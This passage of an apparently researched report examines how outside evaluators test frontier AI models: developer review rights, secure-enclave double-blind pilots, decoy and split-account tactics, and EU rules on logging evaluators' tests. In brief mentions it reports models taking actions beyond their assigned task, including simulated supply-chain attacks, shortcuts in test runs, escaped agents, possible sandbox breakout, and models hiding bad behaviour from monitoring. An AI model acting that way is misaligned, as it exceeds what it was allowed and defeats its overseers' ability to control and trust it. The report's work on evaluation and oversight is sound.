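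OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, updated answers to a questionnaire about risk, and reports of incidents inside the company. METR found the incident reports reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour too. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" on GPT-5 had also made METR more confident that its own measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Charnock and colleagues note that, in a 2025 evaluation, OpenAI also told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

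These disclosures improve an evaluation, but an evaluator with only API access has to take most of them on trust. METR worries that future models may learn to hide bad behaviour from the developer's monitoring, and says that ordinary pre-release tests can't check for this because checking requires deep access to internal systems.

### Who approves the report

Contract terms let developers influence what evaluators publish and when. A confidentiality review lets the developer ask for its confidential information to be removed from a report, and an approval right lets it stop publication. An embargo delays a finished report until an agreed date, often the model's release.

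The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) allow outside assessors to publish their work for research or educational purposes, but only after submitting it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produce, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

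It is sensible for a developer to check a report's facts, and the evaluator should welcome a correction if it has misdescribed the model. But the two can also disagree about what a test showed, and the developer may treat that as a question of accuracy. If the contract requires the developer's written approval, the developer's view prevails.

The version an evaluator receives also affects its right to publish. One excerpt waives the approval requirement for results from the version that OpenAI has made generally available, but expressly not for results from other versions. An evaluator who tested an early checkpoint, or a variant with reduced refusals, would still need approval after the product came out. The same excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model will probably be out of date by then.

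OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it reports that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. It could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

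OpenAI's review of METR's earlier GPT-5 report led to redactions. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on LessWrong that the redactions covered details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone.

OpenAI seems to have used its power narrowly in both cases, but these are cases in which METR did publish. If a developer blocked a report entirely, the evaluator might be unable to mention the report or the clause that let the developer block it. An approval right could also influence a report before the developer uses it, since an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to avoid a dispute over wording.

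Some outside results reach the public mainly through the developer's own summary. In an overview of AI research risk in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers in AI research, and summed up METR's testing as "consistent with this conclusion". Readers can't tell from that phrase what METR tested or what doubts it had.

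Developers do publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card includes UK AISI's jailbreak. Outside testing of GPT-6 Astra found that the model sometimes took actions beyond its assigned task. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, UK AISI saw such actions, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, in a minority of cases even when the instructions made the limits explicit.

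A developer can also correct its own account at any time. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added limitations to its discussion of alignment tests six days after release, and later corrected health scores that a faulty configuration had distorted. Publishing a change log is good practice. According to the contract excerpts, an evaluator that found a similar error in its own results from an unreleased version would need OpenAI's written approval to publish the correction.

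### ARC Prize's deadline

ARC Prize decides when to publish its results, whatever its sponsors would prefer, but does so no later than 30 days after a new model's release. For a model that is already public, the 30 days run from the end of the test. Board members and staff with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing its models or publishing the results.

When results are due by a fixed deadline, people can learn something from a missing one. If ARC Prize announced that it had tested a model released on 1 June, and no score had appeared by 2 July, people would know that something had gone wrong and could ask about it. When a developer has to approve the report, a missing result could mean a bad score, a slow legal review or no test at all.

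Safety evaluators would find this policy harder to copy. Companies want a verified ARC score partly because a good one is useful advertising, which gives the foundation some bargaining power. A report on how to get a model to help with a cyberattack isn't useful advertising, and publishing all of it after 30 days could help attackers if the developer hadn't fixed the problem. An evaluator could still commit to publishing its main conclusion by a fixed date and hold back the dangerous details until later.

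The foundation's deadline also depends partly on the developer. When the foundation tests a model before release, the 30 days begin only when the model becomes public, so they never begin if the company sees a poor score and decides not to release the model.

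## Can a test be hidden from the company that runs the model?

Even under zero data retention, the developer's machines process every question an evaluator sends. An evaluator that doesn't want to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions can use a machine that neither side can look into, or find a third party that both sides trust with their secrets. Otherwise, it has to let the developer see the questions and try to make them less useful to the developer.

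### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, so the machine's owner should see only scrambled data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can run a test in one:

1. The two sides agree which program will run and who will receive the results. The developer can supply a dummy model with the same interface, so that the evaluator can write its test code without touching the real one.
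2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and loads the program. As host it can switch the machine off, but it gets no view of what is inside.
3. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the start-up code to the test program. It signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The signed list is the attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
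5. If they match, the developer sends in its weights and the evaluator its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
6. The enclave runs the model, sends out the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Suppose the evaluator builds the agreed program from public source code and gets a hash that begins 7f3a. If the chip reports the same hash, the enclave is running that program. If the developer had added a line that copied each question to a disk, the hash would be completely different, and the evaluator would not send its questions. The evaluator also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed list, so the developer can't reuse the attestation from an earlier run of the agreed program.

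Attestation shows which program is running, but this helps only if the evaluator knows what that program does, and the code that runs a closed model is often a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code, while a tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that can't send anything out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code the same way.

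In the invented 500-question test, the developer would learn much less from an enclave than from a metadata log. If the evaluator sent its questions as one encrypted file, the developer couldn't see the length of each request, and no classifier would report a biology label unless the agreed program allowed it. The developer would still know who was testing and when, along with anything the evaluator had revealed about the subject while they were agreeing on the program.

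### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that nothing in the trial was secret. It used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology data set in place of UK AISI's questions. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a processor for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud.

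The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation that neither could fully see. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the trial covered only benchmarking and that the evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a closed developer would want to hide. The developer also had to approve all the evaluator's code, so it would have learned the method of a real test even without seeing the questions. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties had to be online at once.

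In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* could still cite only a test on a small language model, and it called for significant efficiency gains before the method was used on frontier systems. Open Philanthropy had already recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined to develop enclave-based evaluations of frontier models, according to Good Ventures. NIST has also described a collaboration with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

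### The first test with real secrets

On 27 August 2026 Google announced a double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on an H100 GPU in Google's own cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark kept by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons.

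Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test using its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

These two pilots appear to be the only published cases, as of December 2026, in which a developer's secret model was tested on an evaluator's secret questions inside an enclave. Flash Lite is a small, cheap model that Google had already released in 2025, so "frontier-class" is a generous description. Neither pilot shows that a developer would accept an enclave for its strongest model in the weeks before release, when an outside test matters most.

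The paper on the pilots doesn't report how the model scored, so nobody can compare the result with an ordinary test over an API. It puts the enclave's slowdown at under 5 per cent, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, and the pilots didn't measure it. Trask and colleagues think the human work of legal agreements and code review is now the larger burden.

Model size is another obstacle. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for the weights alone. Its developer would normally spread it over many machines. Trask and colleagues name enclaves that span many machines as the next step.

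They also admit three gaps in the protection:

- Google couldn't rebuild all of its model-running code from open-source parts in time, so nobody could inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys.
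- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

There is no sign that Google used any of these gaps to read the prompts. But AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the assurance, which was meant to remove that need. The pilot protected the test much better than an API would have, because Google would have had to tamper with its own system to read the questions, which it would have received in plain text through an API.

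The general design sends out only summary scores, but in the pilot AVERI's own staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Seeing the answers is better for an evaluator, because a summary score alone would have hidden the shortcuts that METR's reviewers found in GPT-5.4's runs. Giving this access is riskier for the developer, which can't see what the evaluator is collecting. Only the limits written into the program stop the evaluator from gathering answers it could use to copy the model.

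Both the 2024 trial and the 2026 pilots used fixed lists of prompts, but a red team adapts its prompts to the model's answers, and an agent needs tools, sometimes including the internet. Questions or weights could leak through any connection out of the enclave, so the two sides would have to put the whole simulated network inside it or approve each connection.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain models in cyber tests, because a model that altered its own sandbox would change the hash and the machine would halt. But the chip hashes software as it loads, and they also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the chip had signed the hash. A model that broke out of its sandbox might be able to do the same.

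### When the developer owns the machine

Enclaves protect a customer who distrusts the company renting out the computer. This protection is supposed to fail only if that company and the chip's manufacturer work together. In the Gemini pilots, Google both rented out the computer and developed the model. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, so Google would still have needed their help, or a flaw in their products, to get around the protection.

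Researchers have repeatedly found such flaws. Some attacks infer protected data from side effects such as timing or memory traffic, and others disturb the chip to cause errors the attacker can exploit. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws by updating the firmware, the software built into the chip. The attestation includes the firmware's security version, so an evaluator can refuse a machine that hasn't had the fix. But the firmware is closed-source, so evaluators have to trust the manufacturer's account of what it does.

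Attacks by someone with physical access to the server are harder to rule out, and a developer that tests its model in its own building has that access. In 2025, academic teams showed that such a person could defeat the memory protection on Intel and AMD chips with inexpensive equipment. Neither company promises that its products will stop these attacks. Trask and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a cloud company couldn't recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory.

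The developer may also have designed some of the hardware. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) describes a consumer service that answers private queries with Gemini models. The service relies on AMD technology to isolate memory but runs the models on Google's own processors, called TPUs. An evaluator using a similar system would be trusting Google for part of the hardware as well as the model. Still, the service shows that a developer can run large models for the public on attested machines.

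An evaluator could ask for a machine in a neutral company's cloud, as in 2024, when Anthropic's stand-in model ran at Microsoft. It could also repeat the test on several manufacturers' enclaves, an idea that *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) considers. Repeating the test would make the score harder to fake, but it would also make the questions and the weights easier to steal. Suppose each of three kinds of enclave has a 2 per cent chance of being broken, independently of the others. An attacker would have to break all three to forge all three attestations, and the chance of that is 0.0008 per cent. But breaking any one would expose the questions and the weights, and the chance of at least one being broken is 5.9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single enclave.

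### Proving which model the public gets

Schnabl and colleagues also want to use attestation to stop developers from swapping in a different model after the test. In their design, the enclave publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. A second enclave later serves the developer's model to the public. It first compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model that received the score.

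This would remove the need for a trusted copy of the weights, a requirement that made the statistical tests unworkable for closed models. It would work only if the developer also served the public from enclaves and had every update audited again. The auditor would also share its test with a regulator, who would need to protect the questions as carefully as the auditor does.

They built a prototype in Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The enclave couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), so the model ran on an ordinary processor (CPU) and was compressed to fit into memory.

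| | Enclave (CPU) | No enclave (CPU) | No enclave (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By the paper's figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The introduction gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12). If the 3,000 answers in the invented 500-question test averaged 600 tokens each, this prototype would need more than 11 days and about $104 to produce them, while the GPU would need two and a half hours and about $2.

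Most of that gap comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves would cost as little as five times the ordinary price. NVIDIA's figure of under 5 per cent is far more optimistic. An independent measurement on a large model would be useful.

The lower MMLU score in the enclave probably comes largely from the compression, since the score was similar on the CPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues can prove cryptographically that a compressed copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. An evaluator that could test only the compressed copy might underestimate a dangerous ability in the full model.

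### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information it depends on. For example, a developer could prove that a model with a particular set of weights answered 56 of 100 questions correctly. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code like a hash that ties it to those weights without revealing them. The evaluator then sends the questions. The developer runs the model, marks the answers by an agreed rule and produces a proof that it did the arithmetic correctly with the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

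This lets an evaluator be certain which model earned the score without trusting a chip manufacturer or a cloud company. The developer also can't train on the questions before that test, because it fixes the weights before it sees the questions. After the test, it has the questions and can use them to train the next model.

Bucknall and colleagues looked at two schemes, one proposed by South and colleagues and the other by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, and found that both assume the developer sees the whole audit. This is because whoever produces the proof has to run the calculation on the weights and the questions together, and the developer won't give its weights to anyone else.

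A proof of the calculation can't show that the developer kept no copy of the questions, because copying them doesn't change the calculation. Bucknall and colleagues know of no work that would give evaluators a cryptographic guarantee against logging. In principle, homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, would let the developer's machines answer questions without decrypting them, but it is still far too slow for large language models.

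Zero-knowledge proofs are slow as well. Schnabl and colleagues say one scheme for verifying a model's output is orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. The developer would also have to produce a proof for every answer it gave the public to show that users were getting the model that was evaluated. The method protects the developer's secrets well, but the developer can see as much of the evaluator's test as it could through an API.

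### A trusted intermediary

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral body could take the test from the evaluator and the model from the company, run the evaluation, and report only the result. In the same way, two millionaires could compare their wealth without revealing their bank balances to each other by telling a friend they both trust, who would say only which of them is richer.

To hide the questions, this body would have to run the model itself. The developer would install the weights on the body's machines, and the evaluator would send the body the 500 questions. The body would return the answers to the evaluator with an identifier for the model version, and would tell the developer only that the requests had stayed within the agreed subject and number.

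The arrangement needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically difficult. It would also be expensive, since the intermediary would need enough processors to run a frontier model and enough security to guard several companies' weights. A thief who broke in could take both the weights and the secret tests. A government institute might have the security, but one that also tests models, like UK AISI, depends on developers' goodwill for access to the next model and might not look neutral to evaluators.

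In the AILuminate test, MLCommons trusted a third party, AVERI, with its prompts. AVERI ran them, while the enclave protected Google's weights.

An intermediary that only forwards requests doesn't need the model's weights or much money, but it hides less. If ten evaluators sent their questions through one body's account, the developer would see all the text but not know who wrote which question. Google's Private AI Compute already hides the source of requests in a similar way. Outside companies run relays that conceal the user's network address, and anonymous tokens keep the check that a user is allowed to use the service separate from the query.

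### Decoys, split accounts and single-use questions

Even without an enclave or an intermediary, an evaluator can make its test less useful to a developer that reads it. The hypothetical 500-question test shows how much each method helps.

| Method | Requests | Questions the developer receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 500 | Nothing |
| Nine decoys for each question | 30,000 | 500, among 5,000 | Which tenth matters |
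| Ten unnamed accounts | 3,000 | 500, in lots of 50 | The evaluator's name, unless an account gives it away |
| Each question used in one test only | 3,000 | 500 | Nothing, but the questions are already spent |

Decoys are requests whose answers the evaluator doesn't need. If an evaluator mixes 500 real questions with 4,500 decoys, a developer that trains on all 5,000 still trains on the real ones, so decoys don't prevent contamination. They also multiply the cost and duration of the test. If a rate limit means the real questions alone take ten days, the full set would take 100.

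Decoys do more to hide the purpose of a test. In the search for a secret loyalty, the burst of 1,000 requests on the second day revealed the evaluator's interest in the head of research. The evaluator could send the same follow-up for nine other names chosen at random, so that the log would show ten suspects after 10,000 requests. But the log also contains the model's answers. Decoys would mislead someone who only skimmed the questions, but anyone who scored the answers would find, as the evaluator did, that the model favoured the head of research.

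Splitting a test across accounts works only while the developer can't connect the accounts to the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions to send, and each account it uses has an independent 5 per cent chance of being traced to it, perhaps through a payment card. With one account, there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer traces all 500 questions. With the questions split evenly across ten accounts, the expected number traced is still 25, but the chance that the developer traces at least one account is 40 per cent. One traced account is enough to reveal that a test is under way, so splitting makes the developer less likely to identify every question but eight times as likely to learn of the test. In practice, the ten accounts would probably send the same instructions with their questions, which would make them easy to connect.

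Anonymous accounts are also a poor way to test dangerous abilities. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), using ordinary API access to send thousands of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers would trigger providers' abuse detection. MLCommons submits its prompts through channels that providers have approved in advance, so the providers know who is sending them.

An evaluator can assume the developer will see every question and use each one in only one test. Training on the questions afterwards then won't help the model on the next test, unless that test has similar questions. The evaluator can still run a question ten times in one sitting, because the first run already exposes it. It can also search for the best prompt using less valuable questions and save the valuable ones for the final run.

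Using each question only once requires a constant supply of new ones. A stock of 24,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's first data set, would be enough for 12 tests of 2,000 prompts each. A handful of developers releasing new models every few months could use those up within a year. Scores also become harder to compare. If two models would each answer 40 per cent of all such questions correctly, but each took its own set of 400, their scores would differ by more than 6.8 percentage points about one time in 20.

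School examiners who set a new paper each year also have to compare scores from different questions. MLCommons is adopting a method they use, item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty separately from the ability of whoever answers it. This could put the scores on one scale, but estimating difficulty requires answers to the questions. An evaluator could collect those by running open-weight models on its own machines, so that no developer of a closed model would see the questions before the real test.

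## What do laws, codes and contracts say about watching evaluators?

The most direct rule on this is in Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice. Companies that sign the chapter promise not to undermine outside evaluations by "storing and/or analysing" the inputs or outputs of test runs, unless the evaluator has given "express permission". The Future of Life Institute reproduces the text.

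This goes further than zero data retention, which still lets a developer run misuse classifiers on the text before deleting it. Under Appendix 3.5, the developer would need the evaluator's permission to run them. Without that permission, the developer in the hypothetical 500-question test couldn't have kept its "biology" labels, because it had to analyse the questions to produce them.

The wording can be read in more than one way. A server has to hold a question in memory to answer it, and a cache may keep numbers computed from it for hours, so "storing" can't cover every brief copy. Account names and request times aren't inputs or outputs, so the rule may not cover them. A developer could also argue that the rule forbids only storage that undermines an evaluation, and that keeping text for a month to catch attackers doesn't undermine one.

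According to its recitals, the chapter should be interpreted in light of its aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The developer and the evaluator could both cite that aim, because catching attackers also reduces risk. The evaluator has the better argument, because a developer that could store tests whenever it had a good reason would never need to ask permission.

### Which tests the rule covers

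Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory must carry out at least before it puts a model on the market. Companies also run "lighter-touch" evaluations at other times, and these need not follow the appendix. The appendix covers outside evaluators whom a company brings in to assess a systemic risk, which clearly includes a team testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. It probably doesn't cover someone who runs a puzzle-solving benchmark or a journalist with a paid account.

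A search for secret loyalties is harder to match to a risk in the chapter. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power appears only among the examples that companies use when listing further risks. Unless the search counts as part of loss of control, the evaluator would depend on the company having listed the risk that its own leaders might misuse the model.

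A signatory can also skip outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed the process or was on the market before the Code. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score at most negligibly higher than the old one on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk.

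This exception makes sense for small updates, which developers release often. But it reverses the usual incentive, because the company benefits from a low score. Weak prompts or a small token budget could make a more dangerous model score no higher than the last one. The Code requires companies to allow a wide margin for measurement error, which helps, but the company makes the comparison itself.

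The other exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Can a developer make permission a condition of access?

Appendix 3.5 does not clearly forbid a developer from putting permission to watch evaluators' tests into its standard contract, which evaluators would have to sign to test the model.

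The list of qualifications gives evaluators some protection. They need expertise in the risk, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they have to see, but they don't need to consent to logging. So a company that rejected a qualified evaluator for refusing consent couldn't honestly claim that it had failed to find one. But it could hire another qualified evaluator who agreed. Insisting on privacy would probably work for evaluators with rare expertise but not for smaller ones.

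The AI Office could settle this by stating that permission must be optional and that an evaluator must not lose the work for refusing it. The Office does not appear to have published guidance on this.

### Who has signed, and how a breach could come to light

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter matters only to companies that build the most advanced models, and most of the other signatories are smaller companies.

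Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Those means need not include a promise about evaluators' data.

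A signatory that broke the promise wouldn't automatically face a fine, because the Code is voluntary. But it would find it harder to use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission can fine companies that breach the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Evaluators can't see whether a developer has kept copies of their tests on its servers, so evidence of a breach would have to come from an official request for records or from an employee. When the Code came out, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter warned of gaps in whistleblower protection and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel that allowed anonymous reports. The Office launched one in November 2025. The chairs also wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and wrote that its existing employees were exceptional but "not many".

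### Does Anthropic's 30-day rule conflict with the Code?

Anthropic, which signed the Code, keeps all text sent to its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default and runs automated safety systems over the stored text. If an outside evaluator tested one of these models for the Code's purposes without permitting this storage and review, both would appear to break Appendix 3.5.

Anthropic might answer that the evaluator had given permission. According to Anthropic's instructions, organisations with zero retention must turn retention on before they can use these models. They do this deliberately, so it might count as express permission. But that argument depends on whether a developer may make permission a condition of access.

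The timing may also avoid much of the conflict. Anthropic's retention policy takes effect when the company formally designates a model. It designated Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at or just before each release. Most of the evaluations the Code requires happen before release. Separate private agreements probably govern those tests, and their terms may be stricter or looser than the public policy.

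Anthropic's temporary zero-retention option wouldn't fully solve the problem, even for an evaluator allowed to use it, because real-time classifiers would still check the traffic and the evaluator would have to permit that analysis.

Neither of these Anthropic pages mentions evaluators. Anthropic and the AI Office do not appear to have explained publicly how the retention rule fits with Appendix 3.5.

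Anthropic may be making exceptions privately. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for Claude Fable 5.2. In June the foundation refused to test Fable 5 because ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider. Most likely, Anthropic has since offered terms the foundation could accept, though the foundation doesn't list them with the scores. If so, the foundation got privacy by refusing to test without it. The Code probably played no part, since ARC Prize measures reasoning rather than systemic risk.

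### Time, computing power and access

Appendix 3.4 describes what signatories must give their own evaluation teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same duties to outside evaluators. The list is generous:

- Access to the model, including its internal signals and written reasoning where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), relevant training data and past test results.
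- Time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most of them.
- Enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineering help to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

The 20 days cover the whole evaluation. The Code doesn't require the developer to provide access to the model on all of those days, so a company could count a week that the evaluator spent preparing without access.

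A rate limit can stop an evaluator from repeating a run, even though the Code demands enough computing power to do so. In the earlier example, a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute left no time for a second run within the ten-day window, so an evaluator could argue that the limit breached the Code. Another part of Appendix 3 lists rate limits among the things companies should adjust to bring out a model's full abilities.

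Theft of the weights is a weak reason for a low rate limit on a short test by a known evaluator. A developer could cite Appendix 4.3, which suggests limiting the rate of output to stop anyone from extracting an unreleased model's weights. But the full run in that example used 2.88 billion tokens, most of them input. Even if all had been output, at about four bytes each they would have come to 11.5 gigabytes, roughly 1 per cent of the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

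Developers may also run background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights. These checks are a fair precaution when evaluators work deep inside a company's systems, but they also give the company the evaluators' names in advance.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The short testing windows in the earlier table all fell before enforcement could begin, and they weren't necessarily breaches. Anthropic may not have relied on UK AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 to satisfy the Code, and the AI Office had accepted that signatories might need time to implement all the measures.

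### Microsoft's objections

While experts were drafting the Code, companies lobbied against the parts on outside evaluation. The Bundestag lobby register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent several submissions to the economics ministry in Berlin.

In February 2025, Microsoft objected in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* to a requirement that developers give evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, along with "non-restrictive" access. It argued that this went far beyond normal practice, in which developers admit selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise other methods used after release, such as outside research and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

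Two months later, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argued that outside assessment should be optional. It pointed out that Recital 114 of the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It also argued that expert assessors were scarce and that nobody had yet established how to tell whether their tests were valid. Microsoft proposed that the Code should merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only when three conditions held:

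- the model posed more risk than existing ones;
- the company lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself;
- it could find qualified assessors.

The final Code has exceptions close to two of these, for models no riskier than earlier ones and for companies that can't find an evaluator. It has nothing like the condition about expertise, which would have weakened the Code most because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all have strong internal teams and might never have needed an outside evaluator.

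Microsoft was right that the Act doesn't require external testing, but a company that dislikes the Code's method can decline to sign and prove its compliance another way. Assessors were also scarce, and the exception for companies whose search for an assessor fails deals with that problem. Bug bounties are a poor substitute because they usually start after the company has decided to release the model, and participants usually test it with its safeguards on. Neither submission discusses whether developers may store or analyse evaluators' tests.

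Other industry bodies called external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that the third draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards in the first, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from independent assessment. The main argument against Microsoft's position is that the companies with the most to hide can opt out if outside testing is optional.

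Microsoft later signed the Code with these duties in it.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, either to check a company's compliance when the documents it has requested don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and it can demand access to the model through an API or by other means, including the source code.

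The Commission must state its purpose and reasons when it requests access, according to Springlex, a site that reproduces the Act. This protects companies from arbitrary demands, but it also lets them learn roughly what the Commission suspects before testing starts. The nuclear inspection rules have the same weakness.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules and, unlike the Code, is binding law. Under it, the Commission may order a company to disable "any logging measures that could track or record" the Commission's access to the model, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential.

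The access can also go much deeper than an API. The Commission may ask for the weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can set a minimum speed for the service, and the company must not impose constraints that materially hinder the evaluation. With access to the servers, the Commission's experts could check whether logging was really off, which an evaluator using an API can't do. If the Commission obtained the weights and ran the model on its own machines, the company couldn't log the tests.

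On a plain reading, each set of rules would leave the developer with different records of the invented biology test:

| Record | Anthropic's 30-day default | Zero data retention | Code, if the evaluator gives no permission | Commission order to stop logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Biology" labels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Times and token counts | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
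| Who is testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Commission's order is the only one of these that would remove the metadata. But it applies only if the Commission decides to issue it, and only to the Commission's own evaluations. METR and UK AISI couldn't use it when they test a model by agreement with the developer. An order to stop logging might still allow a classifier to read the text as it passes through, provided it recorded nothing.

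With the logs switched off, the Commission would have to keep full records itself and watch its own tests as they ran, because the developer no longer could. UK AISI needed such records in July 2026 to work out what its escaped agents had done.

A test would not always stay secret afterwards. If the Commission used the results to seek a fine, the company would have the right to answer the charges and would receive the documents behind them, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company could normally see the full versions but could not share them with the company. In exceptional cases the Commission could withhold a document even from them. This arrangement resembles the trusted intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues suggest, and it gives the company a fair chance to challenge a faulty test without seeing the questions.

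### Who counts as independent for the Commission

Under the regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had, over at least the previous 12 months, with the company under evaluation or any other developer.

This could affect the most experienced evaluators. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. If the Commission wanted one of them to test a Google model the following spring, it would have to weigh that agreement, though the agreement wouldn't automatically disqualify the evaluator. Evaluators learn to test frontier models mainly by working with developers, so the Commission may have to choose between more experienced evaluators and more independent ones.

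A developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The developer can therefore raise a conflict of interest, but it can't veto an expert just because it dislikes them.

### California's disclosure law

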